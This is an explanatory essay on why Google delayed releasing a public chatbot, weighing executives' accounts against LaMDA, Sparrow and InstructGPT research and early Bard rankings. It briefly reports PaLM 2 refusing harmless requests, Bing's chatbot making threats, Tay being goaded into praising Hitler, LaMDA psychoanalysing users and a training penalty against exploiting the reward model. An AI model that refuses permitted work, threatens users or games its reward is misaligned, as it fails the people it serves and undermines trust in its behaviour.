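# Sundar Pichai's account of why Google held back its chatbot

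## What Pichai said, and the claim made from it

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, nearly four months after OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT. Google had seemed better placed to go first because its researchers had invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind both products, and it had been building conversational systems since at least 2020. Ten days after Bard opened, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave an interview to *Hard Fork*, a New York Times technology podcast. Commentators often cite that interview to support the claim that Google could have released a chatbot earlier but held it back out of responsibility. Others say that Google was too cautious and let a startup overtake it.

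A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. In a chatbot, the model receives the conversation so far and produces a reply one word (or piece of a word) at a time. This training favours plausible text over true text, so the model can hallucinate, or produce fluent statements that are false or made up. It can also repeat the insults and prejudices in its training text. Developers reduce these faults with further training, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and engineers fit a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way. Whether Google had done the same with its own system by late 2022 matters a good deal.

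### From Meena to Bard

- In January 2020 Google researchers described Meena, a research chatbot that the company did not release.
- In May 2021 Google showed its successor, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), at its developer conference.
- In mid-2022 a Google engineer said publicly that LaMDA was sentient. Most experts dismissed the idea, but it made the system famous.
- In August 2022 Google let members of the public try LaMDA through an app, AI Test Kitchen. Users could not talk to it freely: as Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* explained, Google confined them to a set of structured scenarios.
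- On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- On 6 February 2023 Pichai announced Bard, an "experimental conversational A.I. service" that ran on LaMDA, as Fortune (2023) reported.
- On 21 March 2023 Google opened Bard to the public, a date given by Lokmat Times (2023). People joined through a waitlist.
- On 31 March 2023 *Hard Fork* published its interview with Pichai.

This list contains two waits, which people who discuss "the delay" often treat as one. The first lasted from Google's first working chatbots to the end of November 2022, when no large company had released such a product to the general public. The second lasted the 111 days from ChatGPT's release to Bard's opening, when Google was plainly hurrying. The claim about responsibility concerns the first wait.

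### The all-hands meeting of December 2022

The earliest explanation came within weeks of ChatGPT's release, at a company-wide meeting that CNBC reported on. An employee asked whether keeping the technology from the public had been a "missed opportunity for Google, considering we've had LaMDA for a while", as Entrepreneur quoted the question. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered.

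The phrase "reputational risk", now associated with the episode, comes from Dean's reply. He told staff that Google faced much more of this risk than a startup and so was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Newsio (2022), which reposted CNBC's report. Reputational risk is the risk that a product's errors will damage trust in the company, as distinct from the risk of harm to the product's users. Gizmodo explained the worry that if LaMDA produced hateful misinformation, people might stop trusting Google's search results too.

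Dean also cited bias, toxicity and safety as reasons, and said that some models will "make stuff up" when they are unsure of an answer. He acknowledged the demand for chat, saying it "really strikes a need that people seem to have". 9to5Google (2022) reported that remark alongside his list of problems. Pichai told the meeting that Google had "a lot" planned for 2023 and needed to be "bold and responsible".

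Safety and reputation are hard to separate in these answers, since a false medical answer hurts the person who believes it and, if it becomes news, the company that supplied it. The comparison with a startup partly separates them, because a false answer does the same harm to its reader whoever built the chatbot, but Google had more reputation to lose. Google also had far more users, so its mistakes could have reached more people, and The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that the executives had cited the company's size along with its reputation. Even so, the reason Dean stated most sharply was about reputation.

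Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had dealt with the same weakness by warning people, in a tweet that Newsio carried, that it was "a mistake" to rely on ChatGPT yet for anything important. CNBC wrote that Google, then worth more than $1.2 trillion, "doesn't have that luxury". Eight weeks later Google announced Bard, which it called "experimental", so Google could use a warning label too, though the label may not have protected it as well as it protected OpenAI.

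The two executives made a case to staff for going slowly, but neither described a decision never to release. "We are absolutely looking to get these things out into real products," Dean said, adding that it was "super important we get this right". Google already used its language models "under the covers", in Dean's phrase, to improve products such as Search.

In February 2023 John Hennessy, who chairs Google's parent company Alphabet, gave a plainer reason. He told CNBC that Google had hesitated to turn the technology into a product because the company did not think it was "really ready", according to The Week's *Google didn't believe Bard AI was 'really ready' for a product yet*. Bard had just given a wrong answer about a space telescope at its own launch event, so this was easy to admit that week. His explanation still differs from Dean's, because a product can be ready and yet too risky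 for a famous company to put its name to.

### The Hard Fork interview

In its blurb for the episode, The New York Times (2023) presented Pichai's position as a dilemma between hurrying to catch up and moving slowly with a potentially harmful technology. It advertised a discussion of Google's "delicate balance between A.I. innovation and safety". That framing came from the programme, whereas Pichai's own remarks about care, as the press reported them, addressed a narrower issue.

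Pichai said that Google had meant to be cautious in launching Bard, according to TechRadar's *Google promises to unleash more of Bard's potential in the 'next week'*. Google had never released anything like it before and wanted to see what people would ask. The Decoder's *Google Bard gets logic update and more capable language models* adds that Google gave Bard a small, efficient version of LaMDA, planning to learn from the queries and then improve it. Pichai compared the result to a "souped-up Civic" racing against more powerful cars. He also cited Bard as an example of balancing boldness with responsibility, since Google had not yet connected it to its most capable models. Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search* quotes him giving a reason unrelated to safety, which was that Google was being careful with Bard partly because it wanted to consult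 web publishers.

All of that explains why Bard was modest in March 2023, but not why Google had no public chatbot in 2021 or when ChatGPT appeared.

On the earlier wait, the reports have much less. Pichai said that Google had known about OpenAI's progress and the quality of its team, but that the way users took to ChatGPT was a surprise. He commended OpenAI for releasing it, because a release lets society adapt to the technology and understand it. These remarks sit awkwardly with a story of principled restraint. If the reception surprised him, then Google had probably underrated the demand, which is a commercial misjudgement. And an executive who thought it irresponsible to give the public a chatbot in 2022 would hardly congratulate a competitor for doing so. (He could consistently have believed that OpenAI could afford the risk and Google could not, but then the reason is reputation again.)

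Search Engine Journal, The Decoder and two writers at Fortune all covered the interview. None of them reports Pichai naming safety or reputation as the reason Google kept LaMDA internal before ChatGPT, or saying how much of the delay was due to safety and how much to the state of the product. The common attribution is looser than his reported words, because people have applied what he said about launching Bard carefully to the earlier years, when Google had not launched a chatbot.

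Pichai did talk about responsibility, but mostly when describing what Google would do next. "You will see us be bold and ship things," he said, promising to be "very responsible in how we do it". Meyer (2023), in *It's time for Sundar Pichai to step up*, quoted this line with some impatience. Pichai also used the word to argue for speed. He denied having issued the "code red" that The New York Times had reported after ChatGPT's release, but said he was asking teams to move with urgency, and added, "I think we have a responsibility at this moment to deliver". His reason was the money and effort Google had already put in.

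Another exchange in the interview shows how Pichai thought about restraint by a single company. Days earlier, a group of technologists had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The hosts asked Pichai why he could not just email his engineers and tell them to stop. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports his reply that this would mean little if others carried on, and that he saw no effective way to do it without governments. "You can't unilaterally get safety in A.I.," he said elsewhere in the interview. The letter was about training future models, not releasing existing ones. Still, because Pichai believed that one company's restraint achieves little on its own, he is an unlikely person to cite for the view that Google had held back for the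 public's sake.

### Later explanations

Within about a week, Pichai gave The Wall Street Journal a commercial reason for the earlier wait. He said Google had not released LaMDA sooner because it wanted a good "product-market fit", D'Cruze (2023) reports in *Bard vs ChatGPT*. The term means that a product meets a demand so well that many people start using it. Pichai acknowledged that what was happening in the industry at the time may have changed the timetable. He also said that being first mattered less than people supposed, noting that Google had not built the first search engine, browser, email service or maps.

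Product-market fit can only explain Google's wait up to 30 November 2022. After that, OpenAI had shown that the demand existed, and Dean conceded this to Google's staff within weeks.

By 2024 the question was whether Google had missed an opportunity. Asked this directly in TIME's *Sundar Pichai*, he said that anyone running a company would wish to have been first with an exciting product ("Yeah, absolutely. Who wouldn't?"), and repeated his point about search, browsers, maps and email. He didn't mention safety. This omission proves little, because the interviewer hadn't asked why Google waited, but an executive who wanted credit for restraint had an obvious chance to claim it.

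Pichai returned to the subject at Dreamforce 2025, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, interviewed him on the closing day, which *Dreamforce 2025 Live Blog* (Salesforce, 2025) dates to 16 October. According to NDTV, Pichai said, "Credit to OpenAI, they put it out first." He said that Google had been working on its own chatbot, but that it had not yet reached a level that people would have accepted from Google. He added that in "a different world" Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line".

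Newspapers drew opposite conclusions from this conversation. The Hans India's *Sundar Pichai Admits Google Was Ready for ChatGPT but Moved Too Cautiously* says the delay "wasn't due to a lack of capability" and came from a culture of caution. Business Chief's *What Does Google CEO Sundar Pichai Really Think of OpenAI?* says he told the interviewer that the technology wasn't there yet. Both articles paraphrase Pichai. His remark about what people would accept from Google can support either conclusion, because it combines a judgement about the chatbot with one about the company's name.

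Pichai gave his fullest account in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He rejected the idea that Google had treated language models as mere research. He said it had used transformers in Search immediately and had even conceived the product that became ChatGPT: "It was LaMDA." AI Test Kitchen had offered only a constrained version in 2022, he explained, because Google did not have a complete version that had gone through RLHF, and the one he had seen was "a lot more toxic". "We couldn't have possibly put it out at that time," he said. He added that Google, used to the standards of Search, had perhaps set a higher bar for quality, and that its teams "were figuring out how to get it out". He also said Google may have missed a signal that OpenAI got from watching its models write computer code, where improvements between generations were easier to see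 than in ordinary language.

The press again presented this as restraint. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reported that Google "chose to delay launch due to safety concerns". That summary has some basis, since toxicity is a safety concern, but "chose" is hard to reconcile with Pichai's "couldn't have possibly".

The emphasis has moved over the years from a large company's need to protect its name, to doubts about demand, to an unfinished system. These reasons are compatible, and several were present from the start, since Dean was already talking about toxicity and invented answers in December 2022. Each version also suited its occasion. In 2022 Dean and Pichai were reassuring anxious employees. In 2026 Pichai was looking back after Google had recovered its position, and he wanted to show that it had not failed to see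 the product coming. His 2026 account is the most specific, and it describes a technical gap that can be checked against other evidence, but it is a recollection more than three years old. It deserves some extra weight because admitting that the model was too toxic to release is less flattering than claiming to have been responsible, though it also serves as a defence against the charge that Google simply missed its chance.

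### Three premises and a separate claim

The popular version, that Google could have shipped a chatbot before OpenAI and responsibly declined, needs three things to be true:

1. Google had a chatbot fit for release before ChatGPT came out.
2. Google chose not to release it.
3. The main motive for that choice was responsibility, meaning concern for users and the public.

The executives' statements partly support each of these, but support for one can weaken another. The worse the chatbot was, the stronger the safety case for holding it back, but the weaker the claim that Google had something to ship. If LaMDA was as Pichai described it in 2026, and no competent company would have released it in that state, then Google lacked a finished product and had little to hold back. If a startup would have released it in that state with a warning, then Google did exercise restraint. Its higher bar may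 have come from concern for users or from fear for the reputation of Search.

It is also unclear whether Google chose to hold back its chatbot. Someone may have proposed a public launch and had a superior refuse it on principle. Or teams may have been working towards a launch more slowly than OpenAI, without anyone deciding against one. Dean's remarks in 2022 and Pichai's in 2025 and 2026 fit the slower timetable better. Pichai guessed that Google would otherwise have launched "a few months" later in one telling and "nine months later or something like that" in the other, which suggests a delay rather than a decision not to launch. Google was also already showing LaMDA to the public in August 2022, under tight limits, through AI Test Kitchen, which fits the slower timetable too.

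The further claim that Google lost its lead by being cautious does not depend on its motive. A company can lose ground whether it holds back to protect its reputation or its users, and it can also hold back for good reasons without any lasting loss.

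## Whether Google had a chatbot it could release

Google had working chatbots well before 30 November 2022. Whether it could have released one depends on what "could" covers, because a company that opens a chatbot to the public needs several things at once:

- a capable model, which can hold a sensible conversation about whatever the user brings up
- acceptable behaviour, so that false, abusive or dangerous replies are rare enough to tolerate
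- the means to serve millions of people at a cost the company can bear
- a product people want

Google clearly had the capable model by January 2022. The evidence for the rest is weaker, and weakest for the product.

### Meena and LaMDA as conversationalists

Meena had 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network learns in training) and was trained on 40 billion words of social-media conversation. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" makes sense after almost anything, so it isn't specific. The score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. In free conversation Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best existing chatbots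 the researchers tested. Without its filter and some tuning of how it chose words, Meena scored 72%.

This was a large advance in 2020, but the test mostly measured small talk. It had no separate score for offensive replies or for whether the chatbot could do a task such as drafting a letter.

LaMDA was about fifty times larger than Meena, with 137 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text. Training it took slightly more computation than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, the 2020 model from which ChatGPT descends. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) kept Meena's two measures and added interestingness, safety and "groundedness", the share of replies making factual claims that an authoritative source could support. LaMDA's replies made sense 92.3% of the time. Raters found them more interesting than replies written by crowd workers,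 though the researchers warned that the comparison was weak because the workers had little incentive to be interesting.

### False and unsafe replies

LaMDA did worse on truth. Its groundedness was 73.2%, so more than a quarter of its replies that made factual claims had no identifiable support. In one trial, LaMDA played Mount Everest and answered questions about the mountain. About 30% of its replies contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source.

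For safety, the researchers used conversations in which people had tried to provoke bad replies. Making the model larger barely helped. Further training on human labels helped a great deal, but Thoppilan and colleagues still described LaMDA as far from the crowd workers' level on both safety and groundedness. A public launch would have quickly exposed rare problems, and the researchers noted that most of their testers had found only common ones.

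"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" describes its version of LaMDA as "not the final version", and as a recipe from which Google might eventually make production-ready systems for specific applications. This supports Pichai's much later recollection that the system was unfinished. It is useful evidence because Google's researchers wrote it ten months before ChatGPT was released, when they had no rival's success to explain away.

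### How LaMDA's training differed from ChatGPT's

Both companies paid people to judge replies, but they used the judgements differently. Google's procedure for LaMDA went like this:

1. Crowd workers chatted with the model. Other workers labelled each reply as sensible or not, specific or not, interesting or not, and safe or not.
2. Engineers trained the model to predict these labels, so that the same network could write replies and grade them.
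3. In use, the model wrote several candidate replies and discarded any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the others by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), where P is the predicted probability of each label, and sent the top one.
4. Engineers also used the model's grades to pick 800,000 good turns out of 2.5 million in existing dialogues, and trained it to write replies like those.
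5. Workers checked the model's factual claims with a search tool, a calculator and a translator, then rewrote the unsupported ones. The model learned to imitate their searches and their corrections.

OpenAI published its method in March 2022 for InstructGPT, the family of models that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

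1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and engineers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. Engineers then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. Where people preferred answer A to answer B, training reduced the quantity −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, so the reward model was learning to predict how likely a person was to prefer A.
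3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept it close to the model from step 1, because it could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Google used its labels mainly to choose among replies that LaMDA had already written, although training on selected dialogues also changed LaMDA's writing somewhat. OpenAI used people's preferences to change what its model wrote.

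Google and OpenAI also asked their raters different questions. Google asked whether a reply was sensible, specific, interesting and safe, while OpenAI asked which answer was best, given what the user seemed to want. If someone asked for a cover letter and got a witty remark about job-hunting, the remark might do well on Google's labels but would lose to an actual letter in OpenAI's ranking. Many of OpenAI's prompts were real requests from customers. About 46% of these requests asked the model to generate text and 11% to brainstorm, while only 8% were chat.

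Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN, a set of language tasks that Google researchers had rewritten as instructions, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to that version 78% of the time. They think this is because such collections favour tasks with answers a computer can mark, such as classification, whereas customers mostly wanted writing and ideas.

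OpenAI ran these comparisons on its own customers' prompts with its own contractors, which probably favoured its method, and they did not include LaMDA. But if a model could overcome a hundredfold disadvantage in size this way, LaMDA's size is weak evidence of how well it would have done what users asked.

InstructGPT was not especially truthful. In tasks such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain only information from the text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. LaMDA's groundedness was measured with a different test, so these figures can't show which of the two systems was more reliable. They suggest, though, that OpenAI couldn't have released its chatbot either if it had required reliable facts.

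### Sparrow

By September 2022 DeepMind, a London laboratory that Alphabet then ran separately from Google's own AI division, had trained a chatbot with RLHF. The chatbot, Sparrow, was built on a model with 70 billion parameters. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 rules that the researchers wrote for Sparrow, such as a ban on threats. Raters chose the best of several replies, and in separate sessions they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and judged whether it had. The researchers trained Sparrow on both kinds of judgement. They pointed out that LaMDA's developers had neither collected preferences between replies nor used reinforcement learning.

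Sparrow could search the web and show its evidence. When it did, raters judged the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. People trying to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Because a supported answer can still be false, the researchers also checked the facts in 100 ordinary conversations, and rated about 80% of the answers true or mostly true. They added that anyone looking for errors could easily find them. The training did not reduce stereotypes, insults, or medical and legal advice, partly because the researchers had collected less data on the rules against them to protect the raters' well-being.

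Alphabet had the technique two months before ChatGPT, so it is hard to argue that the method was beyond it. But Sparrow was still a research system for answering factual questions, and Glaese and colleagues said its rules needed substantial expansion before real-world use. Its 8% failure rate under deliberate attack matters because a famous chatbot attracts thousands of people who attack it for fun and post the results. Whether that rate was acceptable depends on the company's standard, and OpenAI's was evidently lower than Google's.

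### The cost of serving it

The full LaMDA was expensive to run. The computation a language model needs for each word rises roughly with its number of parameters, and LaMDA wrote several candidates for every reply it sent. Before it was fine-tuned, the model generated 16 candidates per reply. After choosing one, the full system could run searches to check it.

When Pichai announced Bard in February 2023, he said a much smaller version of LaMDA would need significantly less computing power, "enabling us to scale to more users", as quoted in *Google announces ‘Bard’ powered by LaMDA*. The Decoder noted that this saving would matter at hundreds of millions or even billions of queries a day.

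Cost is a poor reason to have no public chatbot at all, because a company can reduce it by choosing a small model or limiting the number of users. Google owned one of the largest computing fleets in the world and could have used a waitlist in 2022, as it did in 2023. OpenAI was far smaller, though backed by Microsoft, and it offered ChatGPT for free.

### AI Test Kitchen and the missing product

Silicon Republic's *Google opens its AI Test Kitchen to give users a taste* (2022) reported that Google announced AI Test Kitchen, its restricted public trial of LaMDA, in May 2022 and opened registration in late August, starting with small groups of Android users in the United States. Until then, only Google's staff had used LaMDA, according to ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing*.

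9to5Google's *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts* lists three demonstrations in the app. In one, users named a place and imagined exploring it. In another, they named a goal and LaMDA broke it into smaller tasks. The third was a conversation about dogs. Google said LaMDA had undergone "key safety improvements" and told users the demonstrations were not finished products. ZDNet contrasted these limits with the freer access Meta was giving people to its own chatbot.

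The limits reduced the chance of an embarrassing reply, but they also kept Google from learning what people would do with an open text box, since nobody could ask for an essay or for help with a broken program. Pichai was still learning this after Bard opened in March 2023. In Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), he said that many users were asking for computer code, which Bard could not yet provide. He said Google had tried to steer people towards creative uses, but that message was "slightly maybe lost".

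The hosts also asked Pichai how much of Bard's absence in 2022 was due to safety and how much to the product. "It's tough to say," he answered. He said LaMDA had come out of work on Google Assistant, and he praised the product engineering behind something like ChatGPT. He also suggested that Google had looked a bit more at where the models went wrong, while users saw their potential. His answer comes close to admitting that Google had the technology but had not worked out the product.

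### Bard's first weeks

Bard's first public answer contained an error. In an advertisement that Google released with the announcement on 6 February 2023, a user asked what to tell a nine-year-old about discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope. Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Fortune (2023) reported that a telescope in Chile had taken the first such picture in 2004, before James Webb launched in 2021.

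Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February, and its shares fell by as much as 9% during the day. Bard's error in an ad was one cause, but Coulter and Bensinger's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* also mentions a disappointing company event that day and investors' worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft.

The episode is better evidence of haste than of the model's quality. Every chatbot of the time made such mistakes, and Pichai told an interviewer in April 2023 that "no one in the field" had solved the problem (Fortune, 2023). But Google chose this answer for an advertisement, and anyone checking it could have found the mistake in minutes.

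Reviewers found Bard usable but a little dull when it opened in the United States and Britain. Engadget's *Google Bard AI hands-on* called it a work in progress and noted Google's frequent warnings about misinformation. Liedtke (2023), in *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test*, reported both good answers and errors. TechRadar's *Hands on* liked the interface but thought Bard less reliable than Microsoft's Bing chatbot because its sources were unclear. In April, AppleInsider's *Google Bard* judged it worse than Bing in nearly every respect. Bing was a demanding comparison because it ran on GPT-4, a newer model than the one ChatGPT had started with.

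Bard did better on behaviour. Bing's chatbot had produced threats and talked about a "shadow self" in some early conversations, whereas Smithsonian Magazine described Bard as tamer and noted that it refused to explain how to make mustard gas. By March 2023, Google could release a chatbot that behaved acceptably, but it had not shown that it could release a very good one.

### The first public rankings

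A more systematic comparison came from Chatbot Arena, a website run by the research group LMSYS. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A chatbot rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023), dated 25 May, added Google's PaLM 2, the model family that by then powered Bard. PaLM 2 ranked sixth of 17 with a rating of 1042. GPT-4 led with 1225, and GPT-3.5-turbo, the lower-rated version of ChatGPT, had 1143. By the rating formula, GPT-3.5-turbo would have beaten PaLM 2 about 64% of the time. PaLM 2 also ranked slightly below Vicuna-13B, a small open model that LMSYS made by training Meta's LLaMA on conversations users had shared, which is further evidence that the later stages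 of training mattered more than size.

Some of PaLM 2's low rating came from caution. LMSYS roughly estimated that refusals caused 31% of its losses to chatbots outside the top four, and acknowledged that casual voters punish a refusal more than a subtle mistake. PaLM 2 refused some harmless requests, such as one to imitate a computer terminal. It also did poorly on simple reasoning and in languages other than English. The version on LMSYS's site came from Google's cloud service, so Bard may have behaved somewhat differently.

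The gap remained a month later on a test that did not depend on visitors' votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) gave PaLM 2 a score of 6.40 out of 10 and GPT-3.5-turbo 7.94 on MT-bench, a set of two-part questions. However, GPT-4 marked the answers and may have favoured those in the style of OpenAI's models.

### A small model on purpose

Pichai defended Bard by saying that Google had held its stronger models back on purpose, and such models did exist. AI Business' *Google to Boost Capabilities of its Bard Chatbot* recounts that Google had revealed PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022. Around the time the interview came out, Google moved Bard to a PaLM-based version that was better at mathematics and logic, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bard Now Better At Math & Logic By Using PaLM*. This was ten days after Bard's launch, so Google must already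 have had a better model.

But the larger models did not close the gap. In May 2023, after months of urgent work, PaLM 2, the successor to PaLM, still trailed the cheaper of OpenAI's two models. If the small LaMDA had been Bard's main weakness, changing the model should have helped more. More likely, Google had strong underlying models but was behind in training them to do what users asked. Pichai blamed the underlying model when he compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic", but much of the trouble was probably in this later training.

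These results from 2023 can only suggest what Google had in November 2022, but Google is unlikely to have had a better chatbot then and released a worse one under pressure. It probably had LaMDA, which was fluent but not trained to follow instructions as ChatGPT was, and which by Pichai's account was still too toxic. Google could have opened it to a limited number of people with a warning. Without ChatGPT for comparison, those users might have been far more impressed than Bard's reviewers were, and Google would have started collecting their requests and complaints months earlier.

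## Safety, reputation and the search business as motives

Google researchers asked the company to release its chatbot, Meena, in a limited form, and executives refused. The Wall Street Journal reported this in March 2023, in an article that also ran on Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Daniel De Freitas had started Meena as a side project, and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, joined later. They wanted Google to let outside researchers use it, tried to get it into Google Assistant, and later asked for a public demonstration.

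Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said the team had proposed a restricted release like OpenAI's release of its GPT-2 model. He said Google's leadership rejected this because the chatbot did not meet the safety and fairness standards in the company's AI Principles, a set of public commitments from 2018. When De Freitas and Shazeer were preparing to leave in 2021, Pichai personally asked them to stay but did not promise to release their work. They left and founded a chatbot startup, Character.AI.

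The second premise, that Google chose not to release its chatbot, is true of some proposals in 2020 and 2021. Google had not ruled out a release for good, since it reportedly considered one in 2022. A Google spokesman told the Journal that a research prototype is a long way from a product that people can safely use every day, and that the chatbot had not been released more widely for various reasons over the years.

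### What each motive predicts

Google may have wanted to prevent harm to users, to protect its name or to protect its revenue from search. These motives predict different behaviour:

| Motive | After a rival launches | A small trial | A safe chatbot that replaces searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm to users | Stay cautious | Acceptable, because few people could come to harm | Release it |
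| Protecting Google's name | Relax if the public forgives the rival's errors | Still risky, because one bad answer can become news | Release it |
| Protecting search revenue | Relax if the rival threatens the same searches | Acceptable, because few searches would be lost | Hold it back until a rival forces the issue |

A company's concern for users might also ease a little after a rival's launch, because withholding its own chatbot protects people less once millions of them have another. But a false medical answer is as dangerous to its reader as before, so a company worried about harm should still want its chatbot to pass the same checks.

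Google's size, which Dean and Pichai cited at the December 2022 staff meeting, does not help to identify the motive, because harm and reputational damage both grow with the number of users. If a chatbot gave, for example, one harmful answer a day for every 100,000 daily users, it would give 10 a day with 1 million users and 10,000 with 1 billion.

A small trial is more informative about Google's motives. At the same invented rate, 1,000 outside researchers would get only one harmful answer every 100 days. The damage to Google's reputation would not shrink nearly as much, because a single screenshot can spread widely. Microsoft had learned this in 2016, when it withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after users goaded it into praising Hitler. Google's stated reason for refusing to let even outside researchers use Meena was safety and fairness, but the refusal is easier to explain by fear for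 its reputation than by fear for users, and lost search revenue hardly explains it at all.

### Fear of what a chatbot might say

The best testimony that responsibility was a motive comes from an interview that Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, gave four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. O'Brien (2023), in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, quotes him as saying that Google did not want people to be able to "produce stuff en masse without any controls". He thought it would not be "responsible for us to be the people driving that" at that stage.

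He was speaking for his employer, and his statement is narrower than it first appears. An objection to releasing a chatbot without controls does not extend to releasing one with them, and ChatGPT did have controls. Robin Sloan, a novelist who had tested a writing tool based on LaMDA and found it of little use, told O'Brien that he believed Google was being "thoughtful and cautious".

Dean gave a longer explanation in February 2025 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer — 25 years at Google*. He was then Google's chief scientist and had sat on the executive panel that reviewed its AI product plans in December 2022, so he was partly explaining his own decisions. He said Google's staff could talk to Meena during the pandemic, and many enjoyed chatting with it over lunch. But Google judged such systems "from a search perspective", wanting "the right answer 100%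 of the time", and they fell far short of that.

Dean presented false answers mainly as something that made the chatbot less useful. He treated safety separately, saying that the models might produce offensive replies and that Google had to work on this until it was comfortable releasing them. He also said Google had not quite appreciated "how useful they could be for things you wouldn't ask a search engine", such as drafting a note to a vet or summarising a text. This fits Pichai's surprise at ChatGPT's popularity. If Google thought of its chatbot as a bad search engine, it would have seen little reason to take any risk with it. Asked to explain Google's slow start, Dean said only "Maybe" about whether Google would like to have released a chatbot earlier.

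Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was blunter in a talk at Stanford in December 2025. He said that Google had "messed up" by investing too little after its researchers published the transformer in 2017, and that it was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). The word "dumb" suggests that Google feared embarrassment more than danger. Brin is more believable because he was admitting a mistake by a company he still helps to direct. But he had given up his daily role in 2019 and spent little time at Google until ChatGPT appeared, so he may not have seen the refusals himself. He also said that he had launched Google Glass, the company's smart glasses, too early, so he was not recommending speed in general.

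Shazeer made the requests that Google refused, but he has said little about why it refused them. In a January 2023 video interview, he said the chatbot had "caused a bit of a stir inside of Google" and that he and De Freitas thought they would have "more luck launching stuff as a startup". He was promoting that startup at the time.

By 2025 Shazeer was back at Google, helping to lead its Gemini models, and he appeared with Dean on Patel's podcast. He said there that safety matters both for doing good and "from a business standpoint", since it often limits what a company can deploy. When Patel asked whether Google regretted publishing the transformer, Shazeer replied that the company had probably needed to see the size of the opportunity, which often becomes clear from what other companies are doing. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google had paid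 more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team, and that he left for OpenAI in June 2026.

Lemoine, the engineer who said LaMDA was sentient, gives Google the most credit for acting responsibly, even though it fired him. In a 2023 interview with Futurism, he said Google had had a system that did "more or less what Bard does" for over two years, and had spent that time reducing invented answers and bias. He had done some of this work himself, testing LaMDA for bias in 2021. He had also warned Google that LaMDA, which engineers had trained to help people with their needs, had started to psychoanalyse them, apparently treating mental health as their most important need.

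Lemoine said Google was about to release something in the fall of 2022 and dropped it "in part because of some of the safety concerns I raised". He had given the Journal a different date, May 2022, and said Google decided against a release after his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. Google said publicly that his concerns had no merit. If it believed that and still cancelled a launch because of them, it was probably worried about the controversy. Lemoine is also a weak source on the decision, because he was never on the team that built LaMDA and his account gives him an important part in stopping the release.

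Other employees, speaking anonymously in January 2023, said the obstacle was fear of bad publicity. The Washington Post interviewed six current and former staff of Google and Meta for an article that also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). They said some of the frustration with Google's safety process came from a sense that the company never released its newest technology as a product because it feared headlines about, for example, a biased model. A Google employee said people saw OpenAI as newer, with "fewer sins to pay for". These employees wanted to release products, and they may have been quick to assume a poor motive in those who stopped them.

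### Search revenue and the innovator's dilemma

Google earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for ads, and people satisfied with that answer have less reason to click on anything. This is an innovator's dilemma, in which an established firm hesitates to launch a product that could undercut its own profitable business. OpenAI had no search advertising to lose, and Microsoft, its main backer, earned much of its money from workplace software that a chatbot could improve.

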